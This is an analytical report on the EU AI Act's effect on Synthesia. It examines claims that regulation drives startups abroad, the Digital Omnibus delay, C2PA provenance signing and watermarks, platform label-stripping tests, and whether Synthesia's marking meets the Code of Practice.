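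The Act's rules for high-risk systems hardly affect the videos Synthesia is known for, but they could apply to its newer products. Riparbelli told GV that within five years he expected customers to use Synthesia for a recruiting product that interviews candidates. The Act treats AI systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Synthesia has also been developing Skills, in which employees practise conversations with an AI character and their employer can check what they have learned. If employers used the results to judge employees' performance, Skills might be high-risk too. Riparbelli therefore has a commercial reason to care about these rules.

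### Whether the rules drive companies away

Warnings that AI companies would leave the EU predate the Act. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, wrote in June 2023 that the proposed law could lead "highly innovative companies" to move abroad. When Riparbelli said ten months later that everyone was fleeing, the Act had not yet entered into force. Companies can leave in anticipation of a law, but he did not name any that had left.

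In the survey, 16% of the startups said they were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. That is fewer than 20 companies if the sample was only slightly above 100, and the figure does not separate those that might move from those that might stop. It also measures what founders said they might do under a draft law, and founders who wanted the draft changed had a reason to threaten to leave. The investors were more pessimistic, with 11 of the 15 expecting the Act to make European AI startups less competitive and nine saying they would focus on low-risk systems.

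Moving out of the EU also reduces the burden less than it seems to, because the Act covers foreign companies that sell there. Despite Brexit, it applies to British companies such as Synthesia to the extent that they have EU customers. Synthesia told GV that it worked with 95% of the companies in the DAX 40, Germany's main share index.

Mieczkowski made a better version of the argument. He expected startups to go to the US, grow there without the Act and return to Europe once they could pay for "lawyers and lobbyists". The Act also applies to US companies that sell in the EU, but a young company can postpone selling there. Startups were already moving for other reasons, however. Ben Fletcher, a partner at the investment firm Accel, told Fortune (2025) that many European startups move to the US once their revenue reaches $10 million or $20 million. He said Europe had a shortage of leaders with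 experience of taking a company from its early stages to the stock market.

Uuk and Tamkivi (2025), in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, argued more broadly against blaming AI rules. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and Sten Tamkivi is a partner at a venture capital fund. They wrote that starting a company in Estonia takes ten minutes and about €200, while a founder in Belgium pays a notary over €1,000 and may wait for weeks. A startup that expands across the EU then faces different administrative requirements in each country. They said that, by contrast, only about ten companies in the world build the models that the Act's safety and security rules cover, and those companies can afford to comply.

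They are right about the largest models, but their argument leaves out the duties for high-risk systems, which can fall on a startup with 20 employees, so it does not answer Elf. The argument is stronger against the claim that AI rules drive companies away, and Riparbelli's statements support it on that point. He moved from Denmark to London around 2016, about five years before the Commission proposed the Act, and gave talent, science and finance as his reasons. He has complained at least as much about stock markets and pension funds as about AI law. In 2025 he called the London Stock Exchange a "complete disaster", according to Sifted's *Can anything stop Synthesia?*.

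EU-INC, the reform he praised in 2026, addresses the ordinary bureaucracy that Uuk and Tamkivi described. In November 2026, the reform's backers asked von der Leyen to withdraw the proposal and present it again because they feared the EU would adopt a compromised version, the news site Tech.eu reported.

The Act may affect companies' choice of products more than their choice of location. Interviewees told Hacker and colleagues about companies avoiding high-risk products and about sceptical investors. A startup that stays in Berlin but drops its recruitment tool would not appear in any count of relocations.

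### The delay that came

The Commission's position softened within months. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported that an official still ruled out an "overall moratorium" in September 2025. That left room for a partial delay, which the Commission proposed on 19 November in the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May 2026. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint appeal with other campaign groups, said the text "weakens the AI Act" and asked lawmakers to reject it, but they adopted it.

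The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems. The date for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, was postponed by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers was postponed by a year to 2 August 2028.

The letter's supporters got much of what they wanted, but not the general pause they had requested. The duties for general-purpose models, their most urgent concern, had already begun to apply on schedule in August 2025. The date for Article 50 also stayed the same, except that providers got four extra months to mark the output of existing systems. Synthesia therefore gained little for its avatar videos, though it would have more time to prepare a recruiting product.

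The change also came too late to give companies much certainty, because the Omnibus entered into force six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. By then, a startup that had prepared for the original deadline had already spent money that a competitor who counted on a delay had kept.

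## Labels, provenance and Synthesia's claim to comply

Riparbelli's own proposal for dealing with realistic fakes relies on tracing where content came from. He described it in December 2024 on the TED podcast *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate*. People have learned that a tweet isn't true just because someone posted it, he said, and they would have to become equally sceptical about video. He thought viewers would come to "presume that everything is fiction" and that this would be good.

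They would then need a way to identify what is real. Riparbelli suggested that people who take a photo with a phone or make a video in Synthesia would choose to register it in a global database. When someone uploaded it to YouTube, the site would find the entry and show who made the content, when and with which software. He expected most content to have an entry eventually, so anything without one would stand out. He hated the word "blockchain" but said one might suit the purpose because nobody can change its past entries.

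He had wanted something similar since at least 2019. In Romanek's magazine article *Synthesia AI* (2019), he pointed out that YouTube already recognised the songs in a video and said it would be "really cool" to do the same for footage. His example was a 30-second BBC clip with a link to the full recording, so viewers could check whether someone had cut it to make a speaker seem racist. An AI label would not reveal that kind of edit, because the footage is real.

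### Registering content and labelling it

Registration would be voluntary and would treat camera footage and AI video alike, whereas Article 50 is compulsory and covers only AI content. Riparbelli's proposal therefore doesn't require anyone to distinguish AI-made from edited content, which he thinks is impossible. If the law requires labels on fakes, viewers may assume that an unlabelled video is real. Under his proposal, they would doubt any video without a record, so a propagandist would gain nothing by leaving it out.

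The drawback is that honest people whose footage has no provenance record would also come under suspicion, such as a bystander who films a police beating on an old phone or a dissident who does not dare to register anything. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at the Open University, told The Washington Post (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025) that having to mistrust all footage until someone could authenticate it was a "potential dystopia", but Riparbelli welcomes almost the same prospect.

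His proposal also depends on nearly everyone taking part. Until they do, missing credentials "leave origin unresolved", according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). A blockchain can stop people from changing an entry later, but it cannot show whether the first person to register a clip filmed it.

### How C2PA signs a video

Riparbelli told TED that Synthesia was working with Adobe and other companies on C2PA, the open standard for signed provenance data. The provenance record, which users see as Content Credentials, is normally embedded in the file. C2PA has no global database.

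If Synthesia signs a training video, its software writes a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI. The software calculates a hash of the video, a short code that changes if the data changes, and puts it in the manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only Synthesia should hold. A digital certificate, like those that secure websites use, links the key to the company.

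Anyone with suitable software can then check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has altered the manifest or the picture, the check should fail, but the standard lets the signer exclude some parts of the file from the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this and argues that software should detect a change to any part of the file.

A valid signature also does not mean the content is true. If a customer types a false claim into a script, Synthesia's software can still correctly sign the resulting video as AI-generated.

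The record is easy to lose. Social media sites usually recompress uploaded videos, which changes the data so the old hash no longer matches, and many sites discard the manifest anyway. A screen recording creates a new file that never had a manifest. The original file still passes the check, but the check can't be run on a copy without a manifest. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), someone can also strip the real credentials and sign the file again with false ones.

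An invisible watermark survives more of this treatment because it is part of the picture or sound. It holds much less information than a manifest but can point to a copy stored elsewhere, so a platform could recover the full manifest after the file has lost it.

### What happens on social media

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to open, and the notice did not mention AI.

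The news site Indicator ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

When Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Platforms missed content partly because companies used different markers. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's.

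The two kinds of test measure different things. A platform can read the credentials, add its own label and then discard the credentials, which would count as a success for Indicator and a failure for The Washington Post. Neither tested Synthesia's videos, many of which never reach social media, and all three tests took place before Article 50 applied. The results are still a problem for Riparbelli's proposal, because a missing record is no reason for suspicion if platforms remove the records of honest creators.

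### Whether labels change what viewers believe

There is less evidence about viewers. The Washington Post cited research by Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that AI labels effectively informed people that content was fake. The Commission's AI Office also had designs for an EU icon tested on users in several member states. People noticed all the designs, but those with a written word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear than those without one.

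People can notice a label and still believe the video. A bank employee may understand that a presenter is artificial and still believe what it says about money laundering, as the bank intends. Viewers could also believe labelled propaganda. The EU's Code of Practice states that its labels indicate a video's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

### Who bears the cost

Marks and labels may also burden honest users while others avoid them. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore pointed out that someone acting in bad faith can make a file without credentials or remove them with a screenshot. Mike Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, argued in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that the EU's marking rules would most burden people who use AI properly. He was mainly discussing watermarks in text, which he feared critics would use to attack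 anyone who had used AI at all, even for editing. He also considered the danger from deepfakes overhyped.

This objection is strong against visible labels, because a propagandist is unlikely to add one, but weaker against marks that the software adds automatically. The man who reposted one of the Burkina Faso videos could have learned from a watermark that it was made with AI, if the watermark had survived WhatsApp and he had known to check. A watermark would not help with videos from an open-source tool whose user had switched the marking off.

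### What the Code of Practice requires

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance with Article 50. Its first section is for providers and its second for deployers. It concludes that in most cases no single marking technique is good enough, so providers that sign must put at least two layers of machine-readable marking on video, namely digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

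Together, the marks must survive ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping and screenshots, as far as is technically feasible. Providers must offer a free way to detect each mark and test their systems before release and regularly afterwards. By 2 February 2027, they must make their detection tools work with those of other companies. A provider may use a single technique instead of the two layers if it can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well.

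Signatory deployers promise to show the EU icon or an equivalent label with the capital letters "AI" as its main element. The label must appear at the start of a deepfake video and, where possible, at regular intervals. The rule is easier for videos used only inside an organisation, such as staff training. The Frankfurt bank could put the notice on the intranet page instead of in the video, as long as employees saw it before watching.

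The Code lets small firms keep simpler compliance records and provide less staff training. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may also charge for very heavy use of a detection service that is expensive to run, though regulators, journalists and researchers must always have free access. But no provider is exempt from the second layer because of its size. A startup that cannot build a watermark can use another company's, but remains responsible for whether it works.

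### Synthesia's part in the Code

Synthesia supported the Code less than a year after its chief operating officer signed the letter asking for a pause in the AI Act. In Synthesia's *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-generated content* (2026), dated 12 June, Voica wrote that the company had given written feedback in all three rounds of drafting, and had also given oral evidence and demonstrated its product to the chairs and vice-chairs of both working groups. He said Synthesia wanted the rules to be proportionate and technically workable.

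Voica welcomed the Code's recognition that business videos circulate differently from social media posts. He also wrote that requirements such as providing a detection mechanism now depended on a startup's stage and resources. This overstates the flexibility, because a small provider may sometimes charge for detection but must still provide it.

Synthesia had earlier helped draft the Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a set of voluntary guidelines, and published a case study on how it applied them. Voica said this work had influenced the company's approach to disclosure, consent and provenance.

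On 29 July, four days before Article 50 began to apply, Synthesia (2026) announced that it had signed the Code and was "among the first AI companies globally" to do so. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission's list of 18 November has 266 signatories and shows Synthesia under Section 1, for providers, but not under Section 2, for deployers.

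Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also appear only under Section 1, which is common among AI developers. Synthesia must still label any deepfakes among the videos it publishes itself, whether or not it signed Section 2. According to its help page, it applies "the same transparency standard" to its website, help centre and social channels.

### Whether Synthesia complies

Synthesia described its marking differently in July and November. In the July announcement, Voica wrote that viewers could open a video's Content Credentials from a menu in Synthesia's player. Signed downloads, which would keep the credentials in the file, were due "later this year", and the company was still "exploring" invisible watermarks.

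Synthesia was more confident on its help page, as it stood on 27 November, where it told customers that C2PA signals were "embedded in the file" and satisfied the provider's duty under Article 50(2). It answered "Yes" to the question of whether it was ready for the new rules.

Both accounts could be accurate if Synthesia introduced signed downloads between July and November. Whether downloads are signed matters to customers who use the videos outside Synthesia's player. If the Frankfurt bank downloaded an unsigned file and put it on its own training platform, the credentials in Synthesia's player would not go with it. YouTube also reads credentials from the uploaded file and adds a notice if they show that AI made the entire video, which it could not do with an unsigned download.

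Synthesia had until 2 December to mark the output of its existing system, so the missing signatures in July did not in themselves break the law. In early November it launched interactive clones, which let customers talk to a realistic copy of themselves and share it by link. If a regulator treated these as a separate system, the marking duty would have applied from their release.

The watermark is a more serious problem. Synthesia promised two layers when it signed the Code, but the help page lists only C2PA signals as its machine-readable marking. Synthesia's *Stay compliant with Content Credentials and AI labels*, a product notice still online on 24 November, mentions C2PA metadata, credentials in the player and optional visible labels, but no invisible watermark. Unless the company added one without announcing it there, or added one in the last few days before the deadline, it did not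 meet the Code's requirement for video on 2 December.

Synthesia's statement that C2PA signals "satisfy" the duty in Article 50 is stronger than the evidence for it. The Code is voluntary, but the Act itself requires robust marking where feasible, and C2PA metadata does not survive a screenshot. Watermarks already exist, and the Code treats them as ready for use. Relying on C2PA alone would be easier to defend for videos that never leave a company's training platform, but Synthesia also lets customers download videos and publish them anywhere.

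The company's claim to comply is stronger on detection. C2PA is an open standard, so anyone can build software to read the metadata, and the menu in the player lets ordinary viewers see it. If Synthesia adds a watermark, it will have to provide a detector for that too.

The help page also mentions certification to ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and to SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, which mainly concern information security. These certifications are useful to a bank choosing a supplier, but they don't show that a particular video has a mark that will survive compression.

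### Labels left to the customer

Synthesia leaves the visible label to its customers, which the law allows because disclosing deepfakes is the deployer's duty. This division is practical because the customer knows who will watch a video and where, which Synthesia often does not. The Code encourages but does not require providers to offer a labelling tool, so Synthesia does more than it has to by supplying ready-made labels on all its plans.

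Customers can change a label's text style, font and colour and put it anywhere in the video. This helps them match their branding, but also lets them make the label too small or faint to notice. An organisation can turn labels on for its whole workspace, and individual employees then cannot turn them off. That would suit the bank, because it would no longer depend on each author remembering the rule.

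It does not address customers who leave the label out to deceive viewers. Synthesia could reduce the problem by switching labels on for everyone and asking customers to give a reason for removing them. Riparbelli told TED that many customers, perhaps almost all, already introduce the avatar as a virtual facilitator and "not a real person". If he is right, a default label would be a small change for most of them. A spoken introduction alone would not satisfy the Code, which also requires a visible notice on deepfake videos.
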